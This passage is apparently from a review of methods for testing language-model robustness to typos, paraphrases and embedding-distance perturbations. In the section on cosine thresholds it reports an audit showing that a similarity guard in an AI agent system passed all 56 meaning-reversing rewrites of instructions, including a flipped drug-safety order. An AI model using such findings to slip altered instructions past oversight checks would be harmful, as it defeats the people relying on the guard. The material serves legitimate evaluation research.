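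*Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses a program called MulTypo to generate typos based on the keyboard layouts of 12 languages. MulTypo swaps two letters only if a touch typist would type them with different hands, puts more errors in longer words, and does not alter numbers.

Raters shown 15 English sentences with MulTypo's errors judged 10 of them natural on average, compared with 4.8 for unrestricted edits, which ignore the keyboard layout. In Arabic, raters found MulTypo's errors no more natural than unrestricted edits. Models also performed better with MulTypo's errors than with unrestricted edits, so a test based on unrestricted edits may overstate the harm from ordinary typing errors.

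### Typing noise on recent models

Hu and colleagues tested five open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on arithmetic, programming and multiple-choice questions. They used 200 questions from each of five benchmarks and 164 from a sixth, with five random seeds. They protected all numbers and left answer options and formatting instructions unchanged. The six typing errors lowered accuracy by these amounts, relative to accuracy on the clean questions:

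| Typing error | Average relative loss |
|---|---|
| A random letter in place of the right one | 5.9% |
| A neighbouring key in place of the right one | 5.0% |
| Two adjacent letters swapped | 2.8% |
| A neighbouring key hit along with the right one | 2.1% |
| A letter doubled | 1.4% |
| A missing space | 0.9% |

Accuracy hardly moved until errors affected about 12% of the words, then fell steeply, a threshold these averages don't show. The type of error mattered too. With 15.7% of the characters changed, replacing letters lowered accuracy by 23.8 percentage points, while swapping or doubling them lowered it by only 2.4. Edit distance predicted the loss of accuracy fairly well among similar errors but poorly across different kinds. Across 18 kinds of change, including the effects of dictation, the share of original tokens that remained was a better predictor, with a correlation of 0.79 with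 the change in accuracy.

In the MulTypo experiments, the effect of errors depended heavily on the task. Zhao and colleagues tested 18 open models with errors in 10%, 40% and 70% of the words. At 10%, the Qwen models' score barely changed on a test of whether one sentence follows from another, but it fell from just over 50 to about 45 on a multilingual reading test. On school mathematics problems, their score fell from about 40 with no errors to about 27 at 70%.

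A model that performs well on clean prompts may not perform well on prompts with typos. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) tested 41 models on sorting requests to a voice assistant by purpose. Qwen2-7B-Instruct was the most accurate on clean requests, at 71.8%. Typos lowered Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's accuracy by 1.3 points and Qwen2-7B-Instruct's by nearly nine times as much. The comparison used a single random set of typos, so the exact ratio could change with another set.

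*Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* includes larger commercial models and reports bigger losses. It altered one character in each of 10% of the words, in benchmarks of reading, common sense, story continuation and arithmetic. The open models answered 1,000 questions per benchmark, and the commercial ones answered 100. Average accuracy was:

| Model | Clean | Neighbouring keys | Swapped letters |
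|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, reasoning off | 90.8% | 81.5% | 85.8% |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 90.5% | 75.8% | 81.8% |
| GPT-4o | 87.8% | 79.8% | 81.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 86.9% | 73.2% | 70.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.6% | 55.0% | 53.9% |

This study allowed edits to change the numbers in arithmetic problems, so some of the loss in arithmetic does not reflect a lack of robustness. A model that solves the altered problem correctly gives a different answer, which the test marks wrong. When swapped letters or digits affected a number, 77% of previously correct answers became wrong, compared with 33% when no number was affected. That 33% and the losses on the other benchmarks show that ordinary misspellings also caused many errors.

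The two studies differ on whether it helps to let a model reason before it answers. Hu and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B with and without reasoning on 164 arithmetic problems. Reasoning reduced the loss from random letters from 7.3 points to nothing measurable, and the loss from neighbouring keys from 6.8 points to 1.8. In the other study, high reasoning raised GPT-5.4's average loss from neighbouring keys from 9.3 points to 14.7.

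Altered numbers may explain some of the disagreement in arithmetic, but GPT-5.4 also lost 23 points on story continuation with reasoning and 6 without it. Both comparisons are small and each covers a single model, so neither is enough evidence to assume that a result from one reasoning setting holds in the other. A tester should therefore use the same setting as the deployed system.

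## Measuring the change by distance between embeddings

Edit distance puts "unsafe" close to "safe" because it compares only characters. Embeddings come from models that have learned how people use words, so a distance between embeddings could place a paraphrase near the original prompt and a prompt with the opposite meaning far from it. How well this works depends on the encoder, the length of the text, the kind of edit, and which of the three calculations called "embedding distance" the tester uses.

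### Three distances with one name

The simplest calculation compares single words. If e(w) is the vector of the word w, the distance between two words is

d(w, w′) = ‖e(w) − e(w′)‖,

the straight-line distance between their vectors. Attacks that substitute words often use it to find replacements. It handles antonyms badly, because they appear in similar contexts. *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* (2026) looked for the same problem inside modern language models, and found that cosine similarity was a poor guide to whether two words were synonyms or antonyms. Small classifiers trained on the models' internal vectors could recognise the relation. The vectors therefore contain the difference, but a single similarity score hides it.

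Tests on prompts usually compare whole texts. An encoder turns the original into a vector u and the variant into a vector v, and the distance is

d = 1 − cos(u, v), where cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖).

The dot product u · v multiplies the matching entries of the two vectors and adds up the results. The distance is 0 if the vectors point the same way and 1 if they are at right angles.

Researchers who want to prove that a model is robust often use a continuous region around the model's own input vectors instead. For a prompt whose n tokens have the embeddings e₁, …, eₙ, the region is

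{ (z₁, …, zₙ) : ‖zᵢ − eᵢ‖ ≤ ε for every i }.

As La Malfa and Kwiatkowska noted, almost none of the points in an embedding space match a text. Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, measured how much of a problem this is. They trained small classifiers to recognise medical queries and questions about whether the user is talking to a robot. Each classifier took a whole sentence as one vector, and the researchers drew a cube around each vector.

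With ε at 0.005, the classifier provably gave the right label throughout 89% of the cubes for robot questions and 98% of those for medical queries. But the cubes contained only 2% and 0.1% of the generated variants of the sentences, such as misspellings and rewordings. With ε at 0.05, the cubes contained 38% and 28% of the variants, but the proofs succeeded for 0% and 5% of the cubes. Boxes drawn around a sentence together with some of its variants did better on both measures.

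### Why different texts can be at distance zero

Cosine distance violates the triangle inequality, which says that the direct distance between two points is never greater than the distance through a third. The violation occurs because, for small angles, cosine distance grows with the square of the angle. A tester can fix this by scaling both vectors to length 1 and using the Euclidean distance between them, which equals √(2(1 − cos θ)), where θ is the angle between the vectors. This distance satisfies the inequality and ranks pairs in the same order as cosine distance.

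Two different texts can also have the same vector, and rescaling doesn't fix this. An encoder that converts text to lower case before processing it can't distinguish "US" from "us". Encoders also cut off long inputs, and *Choosing a Text Embedding Model* (2026) notes that the limit differs between models. If an encoder processes only the first 512 tokens, a tester can reverse an instruction at token 600 and the distance will still be zero. The tester should therefore check the longest prompt against the encoder's limit before measuring distances.

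A large distance can be just as misleading. Nastase and Merlo (2025), in *Testing the assumptions about the geometry of sentence embedding spaces*, compared two common ways to get one vector from a sentence's token vectors: averaging them all, or using the vector of a special summary token. For two of the four models they studied, the two vectors of the same sentence were almost at right angles. Yet classifiers trained on either vector performed about equally well on most types of language task.

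### An audit of cosine thresholds

Software often treats two texts as having the same meaning if their cosine similarity passes a fixed threshold. A tester who sets an embedding budget does the same. Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, audited this practice, including a guard in a working system of AI agents. The guard is meant to catch rewrites that change the meaning of an instruction, and it raises an alarm when the cosine similarity falls below 0.60.

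Frias gave the guard 56 rewrites that changed the meaning, and it caught none of them. One changed "Withhold the study drug from any participant who reports chest tightness" into an instruction to administer the drug. The cosine similarity between the two versions was 0.9608, a distance of 0.039. That is within the smallest typical budget Maloyan gives, 0.05.

The lowest cosine among the 56 was 0.832, so the alarm never came close to sounding. The guard also passed all 15 rewrites that kept the meaning. Moving the threshold barely helped. Even with the answers in hand, Frias found no threshold with a balanced accuracy above 0.58. (Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on the two groups, and guessing gives 0.5.)

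A common explanation is that embeddings cannot represent negation. Frias argues that the usual comparison exaggerates the problem because it confuses meaning with wording. People tend to reverse an instruction by changing a word or two, but to paraphrase it by replacing most of the words. In the audit's texts, a natural reversal had a word overlap of about 0.72 with the original, and a full paraphrase only about 0.06. (Overlap here is the number of words that appear in both texts divided by the number that appear in either.)

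To separate the two effects, Frias built a set of texts that crosses the decision, same or opposite, with word overlap, high or low. For the drug question, the four variants could be:

| | High overlap | Low overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Same request | List the medicines that are safe in pregnancy. | Which medications can expectant mothers take without risk? |
| Opposite request | List the drugs that are unsafe in pregnancy. | Which medications should expectant mothers avoid? |

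The set covers two tasks, with 10 originals each and 80 pairs in total. Frias tested nine encoder configurations, based on seven models, and reported the AUROC. This is the probability that a pair with the same meaning gets a higher similarity score than a pair with opposite meanings. An AUROC of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance, and 0 means the ranking is always backwards.

Comparing high-overlap reversals with low-overlap paraphrases, as a tester naturally might, gave an AUROC of exactly 0 in 13 of the 18 combinations of configuration and task, and at most 0.04 in the others. With overlap balanced, the same configurations scored between 0.440 and 0.815, and the guard's own encoder remained near chance. When reversals and paraphrases both had an overlap of about 0.72 with the original, the two strongest encoders scored 0.79 to 0.90. Distances from good encoders do reflect a reversal, but a difference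 in wording easily outweighs it.

The guard's scores were most misleading when "must" became "should" or when a quantity changed, even more so than with negation. Either change could easily matter in a prompt about drugs.

The obvious fixes also failed. The guard still performed at chance with a stronger encoder. A formula combining cosine similarity with word overlap reached a balanced accuracy of 0.750 on one set of rewrites but only 0.533 on a set written separately.

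The audit is small, with 10 pairs per cell for each task and a single annotator. One language model generated the texts, all short instructions in the same style. Most of the results for individual cells could be due to chance, and the ranking of encoders could easily change with more data. The contrast between the natural and the balanced comparison is much larger, so it is less likely to be due to chance.

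### Other evidence on negation

Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, compared how close encoders place paraphrases and negations to the original sentence. For example, people rated a paraphrase of "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" 0.96 out of 1 for similarity, but the encoder gte-base gave the paraphrase a cosine similarity to the original of 0.82 and the negation 0.94. Across a standard set of rated sentence pairs, the encoders placed the paraphrase closer than the negation in 77% of cases where people had rated the pair at least 0.8. For pairs rated between 0.6 and 0.8, they placed the negation closer about half the time.

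Cao did not hold word overlap fixed, so these figures partly reflect the effect that Frias describes. Cao's remedy gives more weight to the entries of the vector that best distinguish negations from paraphrases, without retraining the encoder. The resulting improvement is further evidence that plain cosine underuses information in the vectors.

Encoders that match text with images or sounds show a similar pattern. *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) found that adding "not" to a concept moved its text vector in a fairly consistent direction, by 31% of the vector's length. The embedding contained information about the negation that the similarity score did not use. In *The Sound of Absence* (2026), negating a sound moved one model's text vector only 12% as far as replacing it with another sound. The exact figures may not carry over to text-only encoders.

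Training an encoder to notice reversals can make it worse at finding relevant documents. Ralev, Baral and colleagues (2026), in *Training for Compositional Sensitivity Reduces Dense Retrieval Generalization*, trained four encoders on extra examples of small edits that change the meaning, such as negations and swapped roles ("the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog"). The encoders then separated negations better, but the gain for swapped roles was less clear. Their retrieval scores fell by 8% to 9% for three encoders and by 40% for the fourth.

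Ralev and colleagues attribute this to using one vector per text. If that vector has to stay close to the vectors of the main words, it ends up resembling their sum, which doesn't depend on word order. They had more success with a small model that compares every token of one text with every token of the other. A tester could use that model to recheck variants that have already passed the cosine check.

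### What a cosine of 0.8 means

A distance budget set for one encoder can't be carried over to another. Tacheny (2026), in *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?*, compared six encoders on 1,379 sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity. Pairs with a cosine near 0.8 had an average human rating of 0.763 with one encoder and 0.189 with another. People rated about a quarter of the pairs at 0.8 or more, but a cosine threshold of 0.8 accepted between 17.5% and 84.5% of the pairs, depending on the encoder.

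A threshold of 0.8 corresponds to a budget of 0.2, the upper end of Maloyan's typical range. With the lenient encoder, that budget would allow many prompts that are barely related to the original.

The encoders' results differ because each one crowds its vectors into its own narrow region, so even unrelated texts have a fairly high cosine. Researchers call this anisotropy, and *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (2026) offers a check for whether it makes cosine unreliable for a given encoder.

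Tacheny's solution leaves the vectors alone and converts the scores. For each encoder, he fitted an increasing function from cosine to the human scale on 5,749 other rated pairs. The simplest such function is an S-shaped curve,

g(s) = 1 / (1 + e^−(as + b)),

where s is the cosine, a sets how far the curve stretches the encoder's range of scores, and b sets where the middle of that range falls. Before the conversion, people agreed that a pair was very similar (0.8 or more) for between 29% and 73% of the pairs that each encoder accepted at 0.8. Afterwards, the figure was 79% to 86% for every encoder.

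Calibration makes budgets comparable, but it can't correct pairs ranked in the wrong order, because an increasing function never changes their order. If "unsafe" scores higher than a paraphrase before calibration, it can't score lower afterwards. The converted scores also depend on the ratings used for calibration. They no longer matched the human ratings on two datasets that people had rated under different instructions.

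*Beyond Cosine Similarity* (Ai, 2026) replaces cosine with a score that divides the dot product of two vectors by the value it would have if the entries of both were sorted. Across 11 embedding models, the new score agreed better with human ratings than cosine did. But those ratings mostly reflect whether two sentences share a topic, as Cao points out, so better agreement with them doesn't show that a measure handles negation.

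Embedding distance also depends on the length of the prompt. *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* (2026) cites evidence that longer texts have vectors that are closer together. Changing one word also moves the vector of a long text less than it moves the vector of a short one. Some attacks therefore compare only a window of about 15 words around each substitution, according to *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples*. In a long prompt, a budget measured over the whole text could allow almost any one-word change that reverses the meaning.

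### The selective gap

An encoder suits a robustness test if its vectors move little when the meaning stays the same and a lot when it changes. Koomullil (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines*, combines the two requirements in one number, the selective gap. For a prompt x, the tester lists some edits that keep the meaning and some that change it. With E(x) as the embedding of x, scaled to length 1,

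gap(x) = (smallest ‖E(x′) − E(x)‖² among the meaning-changing edits) − (largest ‖E(x′) − E(x)‖² among the meaning-preserving edits).

If the gap is positive, a threshold can separate the harmless edits from the harmful ones. If it is negative, at least one harmless edit lies farther from the original than a harmful one, so no threshold can separate them. An encoder that gave every text the same vector would look perfectly stable under paraphrase, but its gap would be zero.

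The squared distances in this example are invented:

| Variant | Meaning | Encoder P | Encoder Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| List teh drugs that are safe in pregnancy. | Same | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| Which drugs are safe in pregnancy? | Same | 0.14 | 0.36 |
| List the drugs that are unsafe in pregnancy. | Changed | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| List the drugs that are safe in childhood. | Changed | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Selective gap | | 0.22 − 0.14 = 0.08 | 0.12 − 0.36 = −0.24 |

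With encoder P, a limit of 0.18 on the squared distance accepts both harmless variants and rejects the other two. Because the squared distance equals 2(1 − cos), the limit is the same as requiring a cosine of at least 0.91. With encoder Q, any limit loose enough to accept the reworded question also accepts both changed ones.

Koomullil measured the gap on 209 short questions from HotpotQA, a question-answering benchmark. GPT-5 wrote 25 meaning-preserving and 15 meaning-changing edits for each question, and three language models checked them. The gap was positive for only 30% of the questions with OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large and 20% with an open encoder. Adding edits to either list can shrink the gap but not widen it, so a positive gap is harder to get with lists this long.

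The type of edit made a large difference. With OpenAI's encoder, the gap was positive for 97% of questions when the harmless edits changed only capitals, spacing or punctuation and the harmful ones swapped a name. The figure was 87% when the harmful edits used negation instead, and 45% when the harmless edits were full paraphrases and the harmful ones changed a single attribute, such as a date.

On 64 paragraphs of about 110 tokens, the gap was positive for all 64 with OpenAI's encoder and for 63 with the other. This is surprising because one changed word should matter less in a longer text. The median gap with OpenAI's encoder was 0.39, so in half of the paragraphs even the mildest harmful edit lowered the cosine to about 0.80 or less, whereas Frias's one-word reversal left it at 0.96. GPT-5 may have altered the paragraphs much more heavily than the questions, in which case the result is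 weak evidence about one-word reversals in long prompts.

### Choosing an encoder and a threshold

The selective gap leads to a practical procedure:

1. Take a sample of the prompts to be tested. For each one, write edits that should leave the answer unchanged and edits that should change it, covering the types of change named in the claim. Include high and low word overlap in both lists, as Frias did.
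2. Ask someone who did not write the edits to label them.
3. Embed all the texts with each candidate encoder, using the same settings as in the test. Calculate the gap for every prompt, separately for each type of edit.
4. Keep the encoder whose gap is positive most often. If it is usually negative for a type of edit that matters, use embedding distance only to shortlist variants, and let a person or another method decide.
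5. Choose one threshold for all the prompts, based on how many harmful edits the test can tolerate.
6. Without adjusting the threshold, try it on new edits by a different author.

A single threshold may not work for every prompt, even if every gap is positive. Suppose harmless edits to one prompt reach a distance of 0.14 and harmful ones start at 0.22, while for another prompt the figures are 0.25 and 0.35. A limit that accepts every harmless edit to the second prompt also accepts a harmful edit to the first. In practice, Frias found that the best cosine threshold differed by 0.11 to 0.56 between pairs with high and low word overlap. When no single threshold works, the tester has to choose between rejecting some paraphrases and accepting some reversals.

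The check with a different author matters because the formula that Frias tried as a repair looked successful until it met separately written texts.

### Searches that fool the encoder

A threshold that works on a fixed list of edits can still fail when a program searches for perturbations. The program keeps trying variants until the tested model changes its answer, which may be the correct response if the meaning has changed. The search therefore tends to find variants that the encoder wrongly accepts. *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* calls these variants second-order adversarial examples because the flaw is in the similarity model rather than the model under test. In one case, "Two men are sitting down" became "Two women are standing down" and the encoder still rated the sentences as similar. Morris and colleagues responded to such errors with stricter thresholds.

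To find out how easily this happens, the 2020 paper uses an attack on the similarity models themselves, which replaces at least three words with antonyms while keeping the similarity score above the threshold. It compares this attack with ordinary synonym attacks on nine text classifiers, over a range of thresholds. The paper rates each similarity model from 0 to 1, with a high rating for models that let through many synonym attacks before they let through antonym attacks.

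The Universal Sentence Encoder, which makes one vector per text, scored higher for all nine classifiers than BERTScore, which compares texts token by token. The gap was widest at 0.721 to 0.575 and narrowest at 0.383 to 0.382. BERTScore had agreed better with human ratings of translations, so agreement with human ratings on ordinary text does not guarantee that a similarity model will perform well under attack.

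Synonym attacks succeeded more than twice as often as antonym attacks at the same threshold, which suggests that most failures found this way are real. However, the antonym attacks had to change at least three words, and changing one is enough to reverse a prompt's meaning.

### Distances taken from the tested model

Some researchers measure the change inside the language model under test instead of using a separate encoder. Each layer of the model produces a vector for every token, called a hidden state, and the model predicts the next token from the last token's hidden state in the final layer. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) argues that different prompts always lead to different last-token states, so the distance between two different prompts would be zero only because of rounding.

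Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, use this distance to explain why a model's answer depends on wording. Let h₀ and h₁ be the hidden states for two prompts with the same meaning, and p the probability that the model gives to the correct next token. The gradient g describes how log p responds to small changes in the hidden state. A first-order Taylor expansion, which treats the model as a straight line near h₀, gives

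log p(h₁) − log p(h₀) ≈ g · (h₁ − h₀).

A dot product can't exceed the product of the two lengths, so the change in log p is at most about ‖g‖ · ‖h₁ − h₀‖. For example, if the gradient has length 0.02 and the hidden states are 10 apart, log p can change by at most about 0.2, so the probability can change by a factor of at most about 1.22.

In Llama 3.2 3B, the distance between prompts with the same meaning grew from nearly 0 in the first layers to about 70 in the last. The gradient shrank, but not enough to stop the limit from rising. Liu and Chu conclude that language models push equivalent prompts apart, whereas an image classifier they trained drew images of the same class together. Within each family of models, those with a higher average limit were also more sensitive on an existing measure.

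A straight-line approximation is reliable only for small changes, and 70 may not be small. Hidden states also tend to grow longer in later layers, which inflates the distances between them, as *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) warns. This growth may account for part of the apparent separation.

Typing errors moved the hidden states of Qwen1.5-4B more than formatting changes did, and formatting changes moved them more than paraphrases did. The paraphrases replaced only one to three words, so a full rewording might move the hidden states further. This order shows that hidden-state distance measures how strongly the model reacts to a change rather than how much the meaning changes. That makes it useful for explaining failures but a poor choice of norm. If a model reacts strongly to typos, many typos would fall outside the budget, and the test would skip the prompts most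 likely to make the model fail.

The same problem affects distances that weight parts of the prompt differently. Wan, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Magic Words*, present TARE, a method that searches for prompts that still work when someone rewords them. It generates paraphrases within a set distance of a prompt, finds the one with the worst results, and prefers new prompts whose worst paraphrase does better. A second version, ATARE, divides the prompt into components and measures

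d(p, p′) = ‖W Δ(p, p′)‖,

where Δ lists how much each component has changed and W holds a weight for each.

Suppose a prompt has a persona, advice on method and a rule for the output format, with invented weights of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 respectively. Changing the persona by 0.5 and the advice by 0.2 gives a weighted distance of √(0.05² + 0.06²), or about 0.08. If the format rule changes by 0.5 instead of the persona, and the advice still changes by 0.2, the distance is about 0.31. A budget of 0.1 would allow the first pair of changes but not the second.

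ATARE learns the weights from the model's failures, giving a component more weight if changes to it have hurt performance. This helps when the aim is to improve a prompt, because the search makes only small edits to the fragile parts. In a robustness test, it would shrink the perturbation set where the model is weak, and the test would differ between models. A tester who wants weights should set them in advance, based on who might change each part of the prompt and how much.

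## Treating all paraphrases as the same prompt

Embedding distance is an indirect test of whether two prompts mean the same thing. A tester using paraphrase equivalence instead asks a person or a judge model directly.

### A set without a size

This rule fits the earlier definitions if d(x, x′) is 0 when x′ is a paraphrase of x and infinite otherwise. The perturbation set B(x, ε) then contains the same prompts for every budget ε. The robustness margin is zero if the model fails on any paraphrase and infinite if it fails on none, so testers can't use it to compare the size of the paraphrases that different models withstand. To measure size, they need another norm, such as the number of word edits between the original prompt and the nearest paraphrase on which the model fails.

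The tester can still count right and wrong answers. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, put each question to a model in many wordings and summarise the results with several measures. Suppose a model receives two questions in five wordings each. It answers the first correctly in the original wording and one rewording, and the second in three rewordings but not in the original. The measures come out as follows:

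| Measure | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Original accuracy | Share of questions answered correctly in the original wording | 50% |
| Average accuracy | Share of wordings answered correctly, averaged over questions | 50% |
| Majority accuracy | Share of questions whose most common result is "correct" | 50% |
| Mismatch rate | Share of questions whose original result differs from the most common one | 100% |
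| Strict accuracy | Share of questions answered correctly in every wording | 0% |
| Best-case accuracy | Share of questions answered correctly in at least one wording | 100% |

Anyone who looked only at the first three rows would conclude that wording has no effect on this model.

Strict accuracy comes closest to a worst-case claim, but it falls as the tester adds wordings. If a model has a 97% chance of answering each wording correctly, independently of the others, it gets all 5 wordings right 86% of the time and all 10 right only 74% of the time. Two strict scores are comparable only if both tests used the same number of wordings per question.

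### How a chain of rewordings changes the question

In mathematics, an equivalence relation meets three conditions. Everything is equivalent to itself. If x is equivalent to y, then y is equivalent to x. And if x is equivalent to y and y to z, then x is equivalent to z. Paraphrases, as people and models judge them, break the last condition, which is called transitivity. The drug question shows how:

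| Step | Prompt | Shift from the line above |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | List the drugs that are safe in pregnancy. | |
| 1 | Which medicines are safe to take during pregnancy? | An instruction becomes a question |
| 2 | Which medicines can women take during pregnancy? | "Safe" becomes "can take" |
| 3 | Which medicines can doctors prescribe during pregnancy? | The patient's options become the doctor's |
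| 4 | Which medicines do doctors prescribe during pregnancy? | What is allowed becomes what is usual |

A lenient judge could accept every step, but lithium belongs in an answer to the last prompt and not the first. Doctors sometimes continue it during pregnancy despite a raised risk of heart defects in the baby, because stopping it may be worse for the mother. If judges accepted only paraphrases that request exactly the same thing, paraphrase would be a true equivalence relation. In practice, they also accept differences that seem too small to matter, and those differences add up.

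Chen, Ji and Evans (2020), in *Finding Friends and Flipping Frenemies*, used transitivity to enlarge a set of about 400,000 Quora question pairs that people had labelled as duplicates or non-duplicates. If A duplicated B and B duplicated C, their method labelled A and C as duplicates too. This produced over 114,000 new duplicate pairs. It also found 90 pairs that people had labelled as different even though a chain of duplicates connected them.

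Chen, Ji and Evans treated all 90 conflicts as labelling mistakes and reversed the labels. Some clearly were mistakes, such as a pair of nearly identical questions about how to tell whether someone really loves you. But the list also includes "When do people usually get married?" and "Why do people get married?", which need different answers. There the original label was right, and the error was somewhere in the chain. Ninety is a small number for so large a dataset, but a conflict shows up only if someone happened to label the two ends of a chain. *A Multi-cascaded Model with Data Augmentation for Enhanced Paraphrase Detection* (2019) also assumes transitivity, but lets the user cap the length of the chains, which limits the drift in meaning.

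Language models produce such chains when they paraphrase their own paraphrases. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025), chains of rephrased news articles quickly lost wording and meaning, most steeply when three models took turns. In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models* (2025), Wang, Li and colleagues found that over 15 rounds, models instead settled into alternating between two similar versions of a sentence. The average similarity between a paraphrase and the one two rounds earlier, based on edit distance, was 0.60 for Llama 3 70B and 0.86 for Qwen2.5 7B. Switching between models or instructions did not break the cycle. *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that some chains keep drifting and others enter short cycles.

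A chain of paraphrases, each generated from the previous one, is a poor way to fill a perturbation set because the paraphrases tend either to drift from the original question's meaning or to repeat one another. The tester should generate each rewording from the original and compare it with the original. Two accepted variants may still differ from each other more than either differs from the original.

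### Building the set step by step

Faghih and colleagues used a pipeline that other testers can copy, with a few additions from other work.

1. **Generate.** A language model rewrites the original several times. Faghih and colleagues gave GPT-4.1-mini a different hint for each rewrite, such as reordering the clauses or using a polite tone. Such hints add variety, but the results still lack phrasings that users would choose and the model would not. The generator should not receive the correct answer, though even without it a rewrite can do part of the work. *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a problem about someone with five pen pals who stopped writing to two of them, which a rewrite shortened to "the remaining 3".

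2. **Drop broken copies and near-copies.** A script can compare the numbers in the two texts and look for unfinished sentences. In an audit of 400 rewrites, *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models* found 13 with different numbers and 6 that stopped mid-sentence, while eight questions had rewordings that were identical to the last character. Faghih and colleagues then divided the number of shared words by the length of the shorter text and kept only rewrites with an overlap below 0.8. This filter has no bearing on meaning. It discards light but perfectly good rewordings and keeps any heavy rewording, right or wrong.

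3. **Check entailment in both directions.** An entailment model estimates the probability that one text follows from another. Faghih and colleagues required at least 0.75 from the original to the rewrite and from the rewrite to the original. Checking both directions matters because a rewrite that adds a condition may still imply the original. Strictly speaking, questions are neither true nor false, so nothing follows from them, and an entailment model trained on statements may be unreliable here. It can also pass the small shifts that make up a chain.

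4. **Ask a judge model.** The judge receives both prompts and decides whether a user could swap one for the other. It should be a different model from the generator, which may repeat its own misreading. Faghih and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini for both jobs in their main test. A cosine threshold can't take the judge's place, since encoders often score a reversal as closer than a paraphrase.

5. **Have people review a sample.** Reviewers should also see some rejected rewrites, or nobody will notice that the filters are too strict. A small sample can miss rare errors. If 50 accepted pairs contain no mistake, the true error rate could still be as high as about 6%, at the usual 95% confidence level.

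Four rewordings of the drug question show what each filter contributes:

| Rewording | Word overlap | Where it should drop out |
|---|---|---|
| Which drugs are safe in pregnancy? | 5/6 = 0.83 | Near-copy filter, although it is a fair rewording |
| Which drugs are unsafe during pregnancy? | 3/6 = 0.50 | Entailment check, in both directions |
| Which medicines are safe in pregnancy and while breastfeeding? | 4/8 = 0.50 | Entailment check, from the original to the rewrite |
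| Which medicines can be taken while pregnant? | 0/7 = 0 | Only at a strict judge, if at all |

The last row is variant B. Whether it belongs in the perturbation set depends on how strict the tester wants to be, and the tester sets that strictness mostly through the judge's instructions.

### Strict and lenient judges

Michail, Clematide and Opitz (2024) tested paraphrase detectors on ten datasets in *PARAPHRASUS*. Some datasets contained only pairs with different meanings, so every acceptance was an error, and others contained only true paraphrases, so every rejection was an error. They asked Llama 3 8B about the same pairs using three versions of the question. They also tested XLM-R, a smaller model they had trained on PAWS, a set of sentence pairs that share most of their words but often differ in meaning.

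| Detector | Non-paraphrases accepted | Paraphrases rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, asked if the sentences are "paraphrases" | 9.3% | 11.8% |
| Llama 3, asked if they are "semantically equivalent" | 1.2% | 41.0% |
| Llama 3, asked if they are "expressing the same content" | 1.6% | 36.4% |
| XLM-R, trained on PAWS | 30.0% | 18.3% |

Changing one phrase in the question made the same model reject more than three times as many true paraphrases. The trained detector had the lowest error rate on PAWS, at 15.2%, but accepted almost a third of the non-paraphrases outside PAWS. So a good score on one paraphrase dataset is weak evidence that a detector will work on a tester's own prompts.

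Both errors distort a robustness test. A lenient judge accepts prompts that ask for something else, so the test counts the model's correct answers to them as failures. A strict judge leaves mostly easy rewordings, so the model looks more robust than it is. Leniency seems worse because it produces false failures, while a tester can partly make up for strictness by generating more candidates. But generating more helps only if the judge rejects valid paraphrases at random. Llama 3 rejected "The boy looked the answer up" as a paraphrase of "The boy looked up the answer" under all three versions of the question. A judge that consistently rejected such pairs would remove a whole type of rewording from the test.

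People also disagree about what counts as a paraphrase, which limits how reliable any judge can be. A semantics expert and a student labelled 338 closely similar pairs for Michail and colleagues and disagreed on 56. After discussion, 13 remained unresolved, and the benchmark counts them as non-paraphrases. The annotators' kappa was 0.63, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement at chance level.

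Llama 3 8B is small by current standards, but newer models also differ in how strictly they judge rewordings. On school mathematics problems, the main pipeline of Faghih and colleagues kept an average of 8.44 rewordings per question. Requiring GPT-5 to agree as well reduced the average to 7.30, and requiring GPT-5.4-mini instead reduced it to 4.37.

### Stable averages and unstable answers

Faghih and colleagues applied the pipeline to four benchmarks: SimpleQA and TruthfulQA, which test factual knowledge, and GSM8K and MATH-500, which test mathematics. They ran 13 models with settings that remove deliberate randomness, so that a change in the answer would normally come from the wording. Results for some of them, in percent, were:

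| Model | Benchmark | Original accuracy | Average accuracy | Strict accuracy | Mismatch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | SimpleQA | 38.3 | 37.4 | 25.0 | 13.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | TruthfulQA | 76.3 | 73.7 | 58.5 | 9.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | GSM8K | 94.0 | 89.7 | 70.0 | 3.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | MATH-500 | 94.4 | 90.5 | 84.6 | 4.9 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | TruthfulQA | 16.9 | 18.3 | 7.0 | 23.1 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | MATH-500 | 58.9 | 55.4 | 38.0 | 23.3 |

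Average accuracy usually moved by 0 to 5 points from the original wording, and never by more than 7.3. Individual results were much less steady, with mismatch rates up to 23%. For Qwen3 1.7B on TruthfulQA, majority accuracy equaled original accuracy because the model lost as many correct answers as it gained.

Only part of that 23.1% reflects changes in correctness, because a model can also decline to answer on the factual benchmarks. The appendix gives the rates at which right answers became wrong or missing and the reverse. By those rates, only about 11% of the questions moved into or out of the correct group, and the rest of the 23.1% moved between a wrong answer and no answer. MATH-500 has only two possible results, so all of Qwen3 0.6B's 23.3% are changes in correctness. Scoring errors could add to any of these figures.

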